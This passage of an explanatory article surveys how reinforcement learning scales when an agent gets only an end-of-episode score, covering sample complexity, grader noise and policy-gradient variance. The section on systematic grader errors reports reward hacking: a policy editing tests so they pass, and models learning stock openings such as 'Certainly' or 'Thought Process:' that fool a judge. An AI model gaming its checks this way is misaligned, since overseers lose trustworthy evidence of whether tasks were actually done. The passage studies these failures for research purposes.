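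Now suppose the agent gets a single pass or fail at the end, and the probability of a pass equals the sum of the average step rewards. The agent can use the same voting method, counting a pass as a vote for every choice it made and a fail as a vote against. With H = 100, each choice changes the probability of a pass by only half a percentage point, so each vote is correct with probability 0.5025. The agent needs about 430,000 episodes to detect this bias. The effect of one choice shrinks like 1/H while the noise in the result stays the same, so the number of episodes grows like H² log H.

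In an intermediate case, the score is the exact sum of the payments, such as 52 out of 100. Random variations in the payments partly cancel, so the total typically varies by about 5. The agent then needs about 4,300 episodes, and this number grows like H log H.

| What the agent sees | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for each choice | 23 | 37 | 53 |
| The exact sum of the rewards | 270 | 4,300 | 61,000 |
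| One pass or fail with the same average | 2,700 | 430,000 | 61 million |

The gap remains even when the result doesn't have to be perfect. If an average loss below 0.1 is good enough, the agent can get a fifth of the choices wrong. With H = 100, reaching that loss takes 3 episodes with step rewards and about 28,000 with pass/fail labels.

Noise is much of the reason that learning from a pass/fail label takes so many episodes. If the better choice at each step always earned a reward and the worse one never did, an agent that saw the exact sum of rewards could change one choice at a time and identify the better choice at all 100 steps after 101 episodes. The noise in a pass/fail label is on the scale of the whole episode, while the effects the agent is looking for are on the scale of one step.

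### Working backwards from a total

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) began the theoretical study of this problem. One of its motivating examples is a self-driving car, where rating a whole drive is much easier than scoring every moment of it. In the paper's model, the agent sees all its states and actions but only the sum of its rewards.

Each episode gives an equation for the unknown rewards. If the agent in the maze goes right twice in room 3 and three times in room 4, its score is twice the reward for "room 3, right" plus three times the reward for "room 4, right", plus noise. There are SA unknown rewards, one for each pair of state and action. With enough varied episodes, the agent can estimate them by least squares, the standard method for fitting a formula to noisy data.

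*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies an even weaker signal. The agent receives only the label "good" or "bad" for each episode, and the probability of each label depends on the episode through a formula whose parameters are unknown. The paper gives a computationally efficient algorithm whose average loss per episode still tends to zero.

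An agent can also compare actions without estimating the step rewards. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, define the *U-value* of an action as the average total reward for the whole episode when the agent takes that action in a given state at a given step. The usual action value counts only the rewards from that step onwards, which the agent can't separate from the total. The difference between the two values is the average reward collected before the step. The current action can't change those earlier rewards, so the difference is the same for every action in that state, and the action with the best U-value also has the best usual value. The majority vote on pass/fail labels works for the same reason.

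Lancewicki and Mansour also proved a lower bound for agents that see only each episode's total reward. They assume the transitions are known but let the rewards vary across steps and episodes, as if an adversary chose them. On the common scale, regret after K episodes is at least of order H√(SAK), compared with √(SAK) for an agent that sees the reward at every step. An agent that sees only totals therefore needs H² times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. Apart from logarithms, this is also the gap between pass/fail labels and step rewards in the example. Their algorithm matches the bound when there are at least H² state-action pairs.

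Adversarial rewards are a pessimistic assumption. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms for known transitions that need no advance information about whether losses are adversarial or drawn from a fixed distribution. Their regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes if the losses are adversarial, but only like the logarithm of that number if the distribution is fixed.

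### Is there a horizon-free bound for outcome rewards?

The horizon-free algorithms of Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Zhou and colleagues (2026) don't settle this, because they assume the agent knows the reward function from the start. No horizon-free bound is possible in the example with H choices, since each step has its own unknown rewards. The question remains open for time-homogeneous problems in which the rewards are also the same at every step.

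Efroni and colleagues analyze this case. If the transitions are known, their best regret bound is of order SA√K on the common scale, which corresponds to (SA)²/ε² episodes. H appears only in logarithms, but the algorithm must solve a computationally hard problem in every episode. If the agent must also learn the transitions, the bound for their practical algorithm corresponds to S⁴A³H/ε² episodes, which includes a factor of H.

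With known transitions, a short argument removes the logarithms of H too. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the SA unknown rewards, where the weights are the average numbers of visits to each pair. It is always possible to pick at most SA reference policies so that the visits of every other policy are a combination of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. The agent plays each reference policy many times and averages the final scores. If every average is within ε/(2SA) of the truth, the predicted value of any policy is within ε/2, and the policy with the highest prediction is ε-optimal. This takes about

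2(SA)³ ln(2SA/δ)/ε²

episodes, whatever the horizon. For ten pairs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 1.2 million.

For unknown transitions, no published theorem appears to give a horizon-free bound from outcome rewards alone. Such a bound seems plausible, because Li and colleagues showed that the number of episodes an agent needs to learn a model accurate enough to evaluate every policy doesn't depend on H. The agent could then apply the argument above to that model. The published bounds still contain powers of H. Lancewicki and Mansour's regret bound is of order H²S√(AK) on the common scale, for rewards that may vary between steps and episodes. For problems with a linear structure in d features, *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) gives d⁵H^(9/2)√K.

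### Why totals can be enough for recorded data

In *offline* learning, the agent has to find a good policy from recorded episodes, without trying anything new. Theorists long thought that outcome rewards would be exponentially worse here. Suppose the recorded choices were coin tosses. A policy that always makes one particular sequence of 100 choices produces that sequence about 10^30 times as often as the coin tosses did, and a rule learned from the total rewards of recorded episodes might fail badly on it. But at any single step, no policy takes an action more than twice as often as the coin tosses did.

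Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the smaller of these two ratios is the one that matters. Let C be the largest ratio between how often a new policy and the recorded policy visit any state-action pair at any step. Their method splits the data in half. It uses one half to fit step rewards to the totals by least squares, and adds the fitted rewards to the other half. Any offline algorithm designed for step rewards can then use that second half. If total reward is at most 1 and the true step rewards are on a list of N candidates, about

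H³C log(N/δ)/ε²

episodes are enough to predict the value of a policy to within ε.

The reason this works is not obvious, because least squares only ensures that the errors in the fitted rewards nearly cancel over a recorded episode. For example, the fitted reward could be 0.1 too high at step 3 and 0.1 too low at step 7. A new policy might then encounter the first error without the second.

The proof rules this out using a state that the recorded policy visits often, say at step 5. What happens after the agent reaches that state doesn't depend on how it got there, so errors after step 5 can't compensate for earlier errors that vary from route to route. If the earlier errors did vary, the total error would vary too, and the fit to the recorded totals would be poor. The errors before step 5 must therefore be nearly the same for every route into the state, and the errors afterwards must nearly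 cancel them.

Each frequently visited state thus has a fixed error balance, such as +0.1. Moving between two such states changes the balance by the same amount under any policy, and over a whole episode these changes add up to nearly zero. A new policy can change this only by visiting states that the recorded policy rarely visited, and it visits each of them at most C times as often. In their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, Jia and colleagues show that moving to a new policy therefore multiplies the average squared error of the total by at most about H³C, with no exponential factor.

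They conclude that outcome and process rewards are equivalent up to polynomial factors in H, and that any performance gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But those factors can be large. With H = 100, C = 2 and ε = 0.1, H³C/ε² is 200 million episodes, before including the logarithmic factor.

The equivalence also helps little when a language model's state is the text written so far. Each state can be reached in only one way, because the text includes every earlier step. As Jia and colleagues note, C is then essentially the ratio for whole texts, which can grow exponentially with their length.

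### The price in recorded episodes

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) determines the exact power of H. With step rewards of up to 1, it proves that an offline learner may need on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes if each has only one label, given at the end. The known lower bound for data with step rewards is H³/ε², so having only the final label raises the bound by a factor of H. If we divide all rewards by H, the bounds become H²/ε² and H/ε², which differ by the same factor.

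The OPAC algorithm matches the new lower bound up to logarithmic factors and the coverage ratio C. It fits step rewards and values to the data together, then favors the well-fitting candidates that give the new policy a low value. It also works when people only say which of two episodes they prefer, and its bound has the same leading power of H in that case.

The hard case in the proof is nearly the same as the example with H choices. It has one state per step and two actions, and the label is either 0 or H. In this problem, step rewards would reduce the requirement from H²/ε² to about 1/ε² on the common scale, a factor of H². The general saving is only a factor of H because learners with step rewards face a harder worst case in other problems. The proof also relies on the label being as noisy as its range permits. An exact count of how many of 100 independent tests a program passes can be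 far more informative than this bound suggests.

### Exploring without step rewards

An agent that collects its own data has a further problem, because its estimate of the rewards determines what it explores next. For this setting, Chen and colleagues give a bound of CdH³/ε² episodes, where C is now the coverability coefficient. This is about H times the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees the reward at each step.

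The paper also shows that the obvious approach, which is to fit step rewards to the totals, treat them as correct, and explore only what remains uncertain about the values, can require infinitely many episodes in the worst case. A wrong reward estimate can keep the agent in a part of the environment where it never sees the data that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm instead looks for the most optimistic combination of rewards and values that still fits the data. To collect data, the algorithm follows its new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards, once for each h.

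Learning from outcome rewards can also take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when each episode has only two steps. Chen and colleagues constructed problems with known transitions in which the rewards depend on d unknown parameters. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number needed is exponential in d when it sees only the total.

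A simplified example shows how adding two informative rewards can destroy the information in them. An agent chooses a direction in a 100-dimensional space, and both rewards depend on how closely it agrees with a secret direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first reward rises steadily with the agreement, and faster above 0.5. The second falls at a constant rate that exactly cancels the first reward's initial rise. An agent that sees the first reward can follow it towards the secret direction. The sum of the two stays flat until the agreement exceeds 0.5, which happens for only about one direction in 20 million.

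This is consistent with the bound based on coverability, because the agent has exponentially many directions to choose from, which makes the coverability coefficient correspondingly large. But an agent that makes up for a large coefficient by relying on a simple formula for step rewards may need to see those rewards.

### Turning outcomes into step rewards

If an agent can restart from the middle of an episode, it can create its own step rewards by playing on from that point many times and recording how often it succeeds. It can then reward each action with the success rate after it, or with the *advantage*, which is that success rate minus the average success rate in the state before the action.

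Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can be used as step rewards without changing which policy is best. By the performance-difference lemma, these rewards sum on average to the value of the policy being trained minus a constant. Using success rates themselves as step rewards can favor a worse policy. Suppose one route reaches the goal for certain in two steps, while another spends ten steps in positions with a 50% chance of success. The direct route earns a total reward of 2 and the slow one earns 5, so the agent learns to take the slow one.

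These step rewards contain no information beyond the outcomes used to compute them. In the example with 100 choices and pass/fail labels, the two actions at any step differ by half a percentage point in success rate. Measuring that difference for a single step takes about 430,000 continuations, as many as the majority vote requires for all 100 steps together. The method is useful when a few decisions have large effects, since a few dozen continuations are enough to detect a difference of 50 percentage points.

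### When one mistake ruins the episode

A proof with one invalid step is invalid even if every other step is correct, and a program may fail because of a single wrong line. Emadi illustrates the difference between getting most steps right and getting all of them right with a process of 100 steps that each succeed with probability 0.99. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time.

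Maximising the number of correct steps can therefore favour the wrong policy. Suppose another policy gets all 100 steps right in 60% of episodes and makes 20 mistakes in each of the others. It averages 92 correct steps but succeeds far more often. Emadi suggests starting with the number of correct steps, which is easier to learn from, and moving gradually towards the all-or-nothing criterion as the policy improves.

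Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded episodes for all-or-nothing tasks, even if the transitions are deterministic and the coverage ratio C is at most 2. For 40 binary choices, the learner needs at least 2^38 episodes, or about 270 billion, to get its expected loss below 1/8. If the recorded choices were random, almost every episode failed, and a failed episode gives almost no information about which choice was wrong.

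Rewriting the task as a sum does not rescue the equivalence of Jia and colleagues. Suppose we add a flag to the state that records whether every choice so far has been correct, and give a single reward at the last step. The score is then a sum with only one non-zero term. But random choices are correct at all 40 steps only once in 2^40 episodes, while the best policy is correct every time. The coverage ratio C is therefore 2^40, and the number of episodes needed is again exponential in the horizon.

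Ren and Xie describe a middle ground between sums and all-or-nothing scores. One coefficient measures how much two sets of step rewards can differ while producing nearly the same outcomes, and a second measures how much of that difference is lost when the algorithm plans backwards. If both are moderate and the scoring rule has a suitable form, a polynomial number of episodes is enough. For the all-or-nothing task with random choices, two sets of correct answers produce different outcomes in only 2 of the 2^H possible episodes, so the first coefficient is exponentially large.

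Similar lower bounds hold for agents that can request scores for their own episodes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm with only outcome rewards may need a number of evaluations proportional to the coverage ratio for whole sequences, which can be as large as 2^H when the starting policy makes H binary choices at random. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, for language models, improving much on the base model takes exponentially many outcome rewards in the worst case, but a reward based on checking the response after every token can remove the exponential dependence on length.

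These results depend on how often the starting policy succeeds. Suppose the same 100 choices are correct in every episode, and an episode passes only if all of them are right. A single pass then shows the agent the whole solution. An agent that starts with a 99% chance of being right at each step needs about three episodes on average to get a pass. At 90% it needs about 38,000, and at 50% about 10^30. With a good enough start, this all-or-nothing task is far easier than the task with 100 small contributions, which took 430,000 episodes with the same kind of label.

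### How far apart can the checkpoints be?

An episode can also be scored at intervals, rather than at every step or only at the end. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) describes work from 2025 on *segment feedback*, where the episode is divided into equal parts and the agent gets a score for each. In the example with 100 choices, a pass/fail label for every ten choices reduces the number of episodes needed from 430,000 to about 4,300. If each segment has k choices, the number grows like k² log H, so shorter segments help a great deal even if the episode length stays the same.

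Emadi analyses a different kind of task, in which the final result depends only on the last state. Each stage blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, for example because later rework repairs some defects and introduces others. The signal from an early step then shrinks by a factor η per stage. The *critical horizon* is the distance from the end beyond which the available data can't show whether a step was good. In simplified form it is

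ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η)

steps, where n is the number of episodes and Δ² measures the strength of the signal at its source. For 10,000 wafers, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this gives 47 stages. A production line with 50 stages would therefore need at least one intermediate check. With η = 0.9, the critical horizon is 72 stages and the final test is enough.

By the same formula, judging the first of 100 steps with η = 0.85 takes about 57 million episodes. A check every 25 steps reduces this to about 290 episodes, because each check restores the signal. Running many attempts from the same starting point helps much less if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of attempts is more informative than ten independent ones.

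The signal decay limits what an agent can learn from a particular policy's episodes. If later stages blur the effect of an early step, that step also has little influence on how often this policy succeeds, so ignoring it does little harm for now. It becomes a problem when a better policy would preserve the effect. For example, a sound first step in a proof hardly improves the results of a student who nearly always makes a mistake later, but a careful student needs it to succeed.

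Emadi proves that if every stage blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks protect best against the worst case. If some stages blur it more, the checks should be closer together there. To keep the number of episodes polynomial in the horizon H, the distance between checks can grow only like log H, so the number of checks must grow at least like H/log H. When the horizon grows from a thousand steps to a million, the distance can double, so each episode needs about 500 times as many checks.

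## How does noise in the final score interact with the horizon?

A coding agent that spends hundreds of steps on a bug may fail the final check because its fix is bad. But a good fix can also fail because a download timed out, a reviewer clicked the wrong button, or the tests reject every fix that renames a file. More data and longer tasks affect these three kinds of error differently.

The failed download comes from randomness in the environment. The score is correct, but the same decisions would usually have led to a better one. The agent's own randomness has the same effect. Emadi notes that it is harder to trace a result back to early steps at a higher sampling temperature, which makes a language model's text more varied.

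The other two cases are mistakes by the *grader* or *verifier*, the person, program or model that assigns the score. The reviewer's slip is a random error, which depends only on whether the agent succeeded. The tests that reject renamed files make a systematic error, which depends on how the agent did the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that an agent can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

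### Detecting a one-point improvement

Suppose that running the tests before editing the code raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 51%. To detect this, we play n episodes with each option and compare the results. The difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). A common standard is 5% significance (a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real one). The true difference must then be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so we need

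n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

episodes per option.

The horizon does not appear in this formula. At a 50% success rate, a pass/fail result has a variance of 1/4 whether the episode has 10 steps or 10,000, so a longer episode doesn't make the final score noisier. But when H decisions contribute equally, as in the earlier example with H choices, each decision's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/H, and the number of episodes needed to detect it grows like H². An effect of one percentage point at H = 100 becomes 0.1 percentage points at H = 1,000, and detecting it takes 3.9 million episodes per option.

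In other long tasks, only a few decisions have much effect on the outcome. If choosing the right library at the start raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, about 90 episodes per option are enough to detect the difference, regardless of how many steps follow, as long as those steps don't erase the effect. If the agent doesn't know which of 1,000 decisions matters, testing each at 5% significance would make about 50 irrelevant decisions look important. Dividing the 5% threshold by 1,000 corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 280 episodes per option. If the agent varies all its decisions at random, every episode tests all of them, so the total number of episodes grows only like log H.

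Some of the noise in the score comes from the choice of task, and a learner can remove this part by comparing the two options on the same tasks. If half the tasks have a success rate of 90% and the other half 10%, this reduces the number of episodes needed from 39,000 to about 14,000. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, makes a similar comparison by sampling a group of attempts at one task and judging each attempt against the group's average.

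### When the grader makes random mistakes

If a grader flips 10% of results at random, success rates of 50% and 51% become pass rates of 50% and 50.8%. The gap shrinks to 0.8 of its original size while the noise stays the same, so the number of episodes needed per option rises by a factor of 1/0.8², from 39,000 to about 61,000.

Grading errors multiply an action's effect on the expected score by J = 1 − FP − FN, where FP is the share of failures that the grader passes and FN is the share of successes that it fails. At success rates near 50%, the number of episodes needed grows by a factor of about 1/J². A grader that flips 40% of results has J = 0.2, so learning takes about 25 times as many episodes. At J = 0 the scores carry no information about success, and below zero failures score higher than successes on average.

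The factor 1/J² is the same for every horizon, but it applies only when the success rate is near 50%, and long tasks often have lower success rates. At 99% success per step, for instance, an agent completes only 1% of 458-step tasks in which every step must succeed. The next table gives the number of episodes per option needed to detect a one-point improvement from each starting success rate.

| Success rate | Correct grader | Fails 10% of successes | Passes 10% of failures | Both |
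|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 61,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 2,600 | 19,500 | 24,400 |

When only 1% of episodes succeed, a grader that passes 10% of failures produces about ten false passes for every real success. Wrongly failing 10% of the successes hardly matters by comparison. False passes are therefore the more harmful kind of random error for an agent that is just starting to learn a long task.

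Theorists can handle random errors in the score because these errors cancel out on average. Ren and Xie's guarantee for recorded episodes allows any amount of noise within the score's range, as long as the average score for a given episode equals its true total reward. A pass/fail score with known random error rates meets this condition after we subtract the false positive rate (FP) and divide by J, the true positive rate minus FP.

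Grading each episode several times and taking the majority verdict may also remove random grading errors without playing more episodes, which helps when each one takes hours. Five independent gradings, each with a 10% error rate, give a wrong majority less than 1% of the time. But rerunning the same program repeats its mistakes, and different models often make similar ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges are worth only about two independent votes.

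### Errors that remain however many episodes the agent plays

Suppose policy A solves 60% of its tasks and policy B solves 50%, but in half of its failures B edits the tests so that they pass. On average, the grader then passes 60% of A's episodes and 75% of B's. B has the better record about two times in three after 10 episodes with each policy, and about 99% of the time after 100, so more data makes the agent more certain that B is better, even though A solves more tasks.

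If the grader's average score for every policy is within β of the policy's true value, the policy with the best average score can be up to 2β worse than the best policy. With β = 0.05, no number of episodes can guarantee a loss below 10 percentage points. The sample complexities in the earlier sections apply only to the part of the error above 2β.

Scoring more steps can raise the error floor. A final score contributes its bias once, but if the agent adds up 100 step scores that are each too high by 0.1% of the maximum total, the sum is too high by 10%. Frequent checks make credit assignment easier, but they also create more places for systematic error. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which researchers trained a model on step scores from another model, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the trained model's answers, because the step grader had been rewarding style.

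Real graders make systematic errors, both rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such errors without a human referee. It involves rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning, say from 1/2 to 0.5. If the checker rejects the new version, it has made an error.

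The grader's error rate can be misleading if it is measured before training, because the agent learns to do whatever the grader passes. Long episodes give the agent more opportunities to find a loophole. If it finds one with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, it does so in 1% of 100-step episodes and 63% of 10,000-step episodes. The agent also gains more from a loophole when it rarely succeeds honestly. A trick that works half the time would lower the reward of an agent that solves 85% of its tasks, but would multiply the reward by 50 for one that solves 1%.

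### What happened when researchers trained models on wrong scores

In most experiments on this question, researchers train a language model on short mathematics or programming tasks with some of the scores deliberately corrupted, then test it with a correct grader.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to write small Python programs. In one version, they inverted all test results for a random share of the groups. In another, they corrupted individual attempts or test results. Rad and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, also used programming tasks. Their analysis predicts that while J is positive, random errors slow learning but do not stop it, and their experiments reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0.

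*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) studied systematic errors in simple arithmetic tasks by marking as correct any answer with a particular feature, such as the word "python" or the opening "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report these results and those of two other studies. Lv and colleagues inverted the scores for whole questions, and Zhu and colleagues replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with training on correct scores.

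| Study | Error in the training scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups inverted | under 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups inverted | 2.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of single attempts or tests inverted | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions inverted | 3.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | J = 0.3, mostly false failures | 4.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | J = 0.3, mostly false passes | 6.2 |
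| Zhu and colleagues | 10% of reference answers wrong | 1.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | All reference answers wrong | 9.8 |
| Egashira and colleagues | "Certainly" always passes | 21 |
| Egashira and colleagues | "python" always passes | 85 |

Inverted groups cause only small losses because correct updates still outnumber reversed ones. Inverting every score in a group exactly reverses the update for that task, so at 20% noise, four updates in five point the right way and the average update keeps 60% of its strength. By the 1/J² rule, training should need about 2.8 times as many episodes at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. Plesner and colleagues did see a large drop in performance at 40%, but their estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

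In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the "python" loophole left the model with a success rate of 0.6%. A loophole that worked only half the time didn't do this damage, because the model gained too little from it. Switching to a correct grader at every tenth training step turned permanent losses into delays, but preventing a complete collapse required a correct grader at every second step. They conclude that overall measures such as the error rate or J don't predict how training will turn out.

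Graders can fail in the same way without being deliberately corrupted. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 30-billion-parameter model that predicted the test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it fell to 0.704. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model learned to use stock openings that its judge accepted, and 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

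Trainers can correct for random errors if they know the error rates. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, kept a fast rule-based checker and used a small language model to re-examine some of the answers it rejected. They used the results to estimate the false-failure rate and correct the updates. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders but failed on Zhu and colleagues' wrong reference answers, even with the true error rates.

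How far the tolerance for random errors extends is unclear, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random scores, possibly because it had already seen the problems. With correct scores, it improved by 29.1 points. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model collapsed at 30% noise.

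Gupta and Joshi found no study that trains agents on long tasks with a faulty grader, and the evidence on such tasks comes from audits. An automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

### Does a pass/fail score provide only one bit?

A separate argument sets a limit on what an agent can learn even from a perfect grader. A pass/fail score has two possible values, so it provides at most one bit of information. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average amount is

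−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula in *bits per sample*. It gives one bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A grader that flips 10% of results reduces the first figure to 0.53 bits and the second to 0.025.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with ordinary pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). During most of pretraining, a language model gets about three bits of information from each token. In reinforcement learning, an episode of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an episode has a million tokens. He therefore estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

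*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) derives the limit from how language models usually learn. A *policy-gradient* method computes the change in the model's weights that would make an episode more likely, then multiplies it by the *advantage*, here the episode's score minus an average. Only the advantage depends on the unknown reward function, so the update can't contain more information about that function than the advantage does, even if it changes billions of weights.

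Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each should provide at most 320,000 bits, so a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store them. They tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Even the smallest version, with 3 million weights, learned as well as training all the weights. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because 3 million weights could store several million bits.

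The limit on information per episode is the same for every horizon, so information per token falls as episodes get longer. Whether longer tasks need more episodes depends on how much the agent has to learn. A task with 1,000 unrelated left-or-right choices has 1,000 bits to discover, which takes at least 1,000 episodes. If one rule determines all 1,000 choices, the agent only has to discover the rule. This is consistent with the theorems for time-inhomogeneous and time-homogeneous problems.

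However, the limit greatly underestimates the number of episodes needed, because most of the bit usually reflects chance. If a policy's success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 51%, each episode gives a full bit about its own result, but only about 0.00007 bits about which rate is correct. The 100 choices in the earlier example also amount to 100 bits, but learning them from pass/fail scores took about 430,000 episodes.

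### What else the agent can learn from an episode

Ord acknowledges that his comparison overstates the disadvantage in one respect, because much of what a model learns from internet text is of little use. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, uses this to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models, sometimes within ten updates. Predicting text provides many bits about everything, while the final score provides a few bits about the task itself. Those few bits could not teach a model language from scratch, and the post adds that reinforcement learning works this way only when a pretrained model is already close to a good policy.

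Another reply concerns the trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw and did. In an online debate about the claim by Schulman and his co-authors, some researchers asked whether an update with billions of components must contain more than one bit. *sft v rl* (2025), a post collecting these exchanges, gives a proof for a simple case in which the agent must guess a hidden symbol. The agent generates its text before it learns anything about the symbol, so the text contains no information about it, and multiplying the text's gradient by the score adds only the information in the score. By the same reasoning, 32 attempts at one problem provide at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, because only one answer is right. This reduces the 320,000 bits to about 50,000. Feedback on each of T steps could provide up to T bits.

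The proof assumes that the agent's text is unrelated to the unknown answer. That holds when a model answers a mathematics problem without tools, but not when an agent gets replies from its environment. A compiler error, for example, contains information about the program that the final score does not. Patel makes a similar point about people, arguing that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns far more from the years of running it than from the failure itself. Schulman et al. also limit their claim, noting that an algorithm that learns to predict its observations could extract much more information from each episode.

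The tabular algorithms with horizon-free bounds learn from every transition, whatever the final score. The agent at the lock with visible positions does too, and it finds the combination even though every episode before the last scores zero. A policy-gradient method that uses only the final score would learn nothing from those failures, because every advantage is zero when all attempts get the same score.

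## How do policy-gradient methods that start from a pretrained model scale with the horizon?

Companies train language models with much simpler methods than the algorithms that have the best guarantees, such as MVP. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, samples attempts from the current model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. PPO and GRPO, the methods in common use today, refine it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call this passive exploration, because nothing in these methods pushes the model to try something new. The model finds a new kind of solution only by chance, so the number of episodes needed depends heavily on how often the starting model already succeeds.

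### One score multiplies every step

Let θ stand for the model's weights, τ for an episode, p(τ) for its probability under the current weights and R(τ) for its score. The average score is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the average score is

∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)].

The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear because they don't depend on θ. What remains is

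∇J = E[R(τ) · (∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H))],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. REINFORCE plays a batch of episodes and averages the expression in square brackets. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the environment. But after a success, the update makes every action in the episode more likely, including the bad ones.

Each term in the sum averages zero under the current policy, and terms from different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the terms are similar in size, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to H. The final score then multiplies the whole sum.

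The earlier task with H equal choices shows how much this matters. At every step, the agent picks one of two options with equal probability, and the better option raises the chance of a pass by 1/(2H). Each step has its own weight. If we subtract the average score of 1/2 from each result, every component of the estimated gradient is either +1/4 or −1/4, and the total variance is about H/16. Every component of the true gradient has size 1/(8H), so its squared length is 1/(64H). The variance is therefore about 4H² times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging over a batch makes the two equal at about 40,000 episodes for H = 100 and 4 million for H = 1,000.

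The average score that we subtracted is called a *baseline*. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the terms it multiplies average to zero, and in this example it halves the variance. Another common way to reduce variance is to multiply each action's gradient term only by the rewards that come after that action. This doesn't reduce the variance in a task with an outcome reward, because the only reward comes after every action.

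If the same choice is right at every step and a single weight controls all of them, the small effects add up and the ratio falls to 4H, or 400 episodes for H = 100. The ratio still grows with the horizon, although the task gets no harder. A policy that always chooses the better side passes 3/4 of the time and one that always chooses the worse side passes 1/4 of the time, so about a dozen episodes with each are enough to tell them apart at any horizon. The policy gradient needs more because it makes each choice by coin toss, so every episode mixes the two choices in almost equal numbers.

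### When every attempt in a group fails

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. In its standard form, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

and this number multiplies every step of the attempt. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9, while each failed attempt gets −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Plain REINFORCE has a similar problem. As Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point out, its estimated gradient is zero with pass/fail scores unless the batch contains a correct response.

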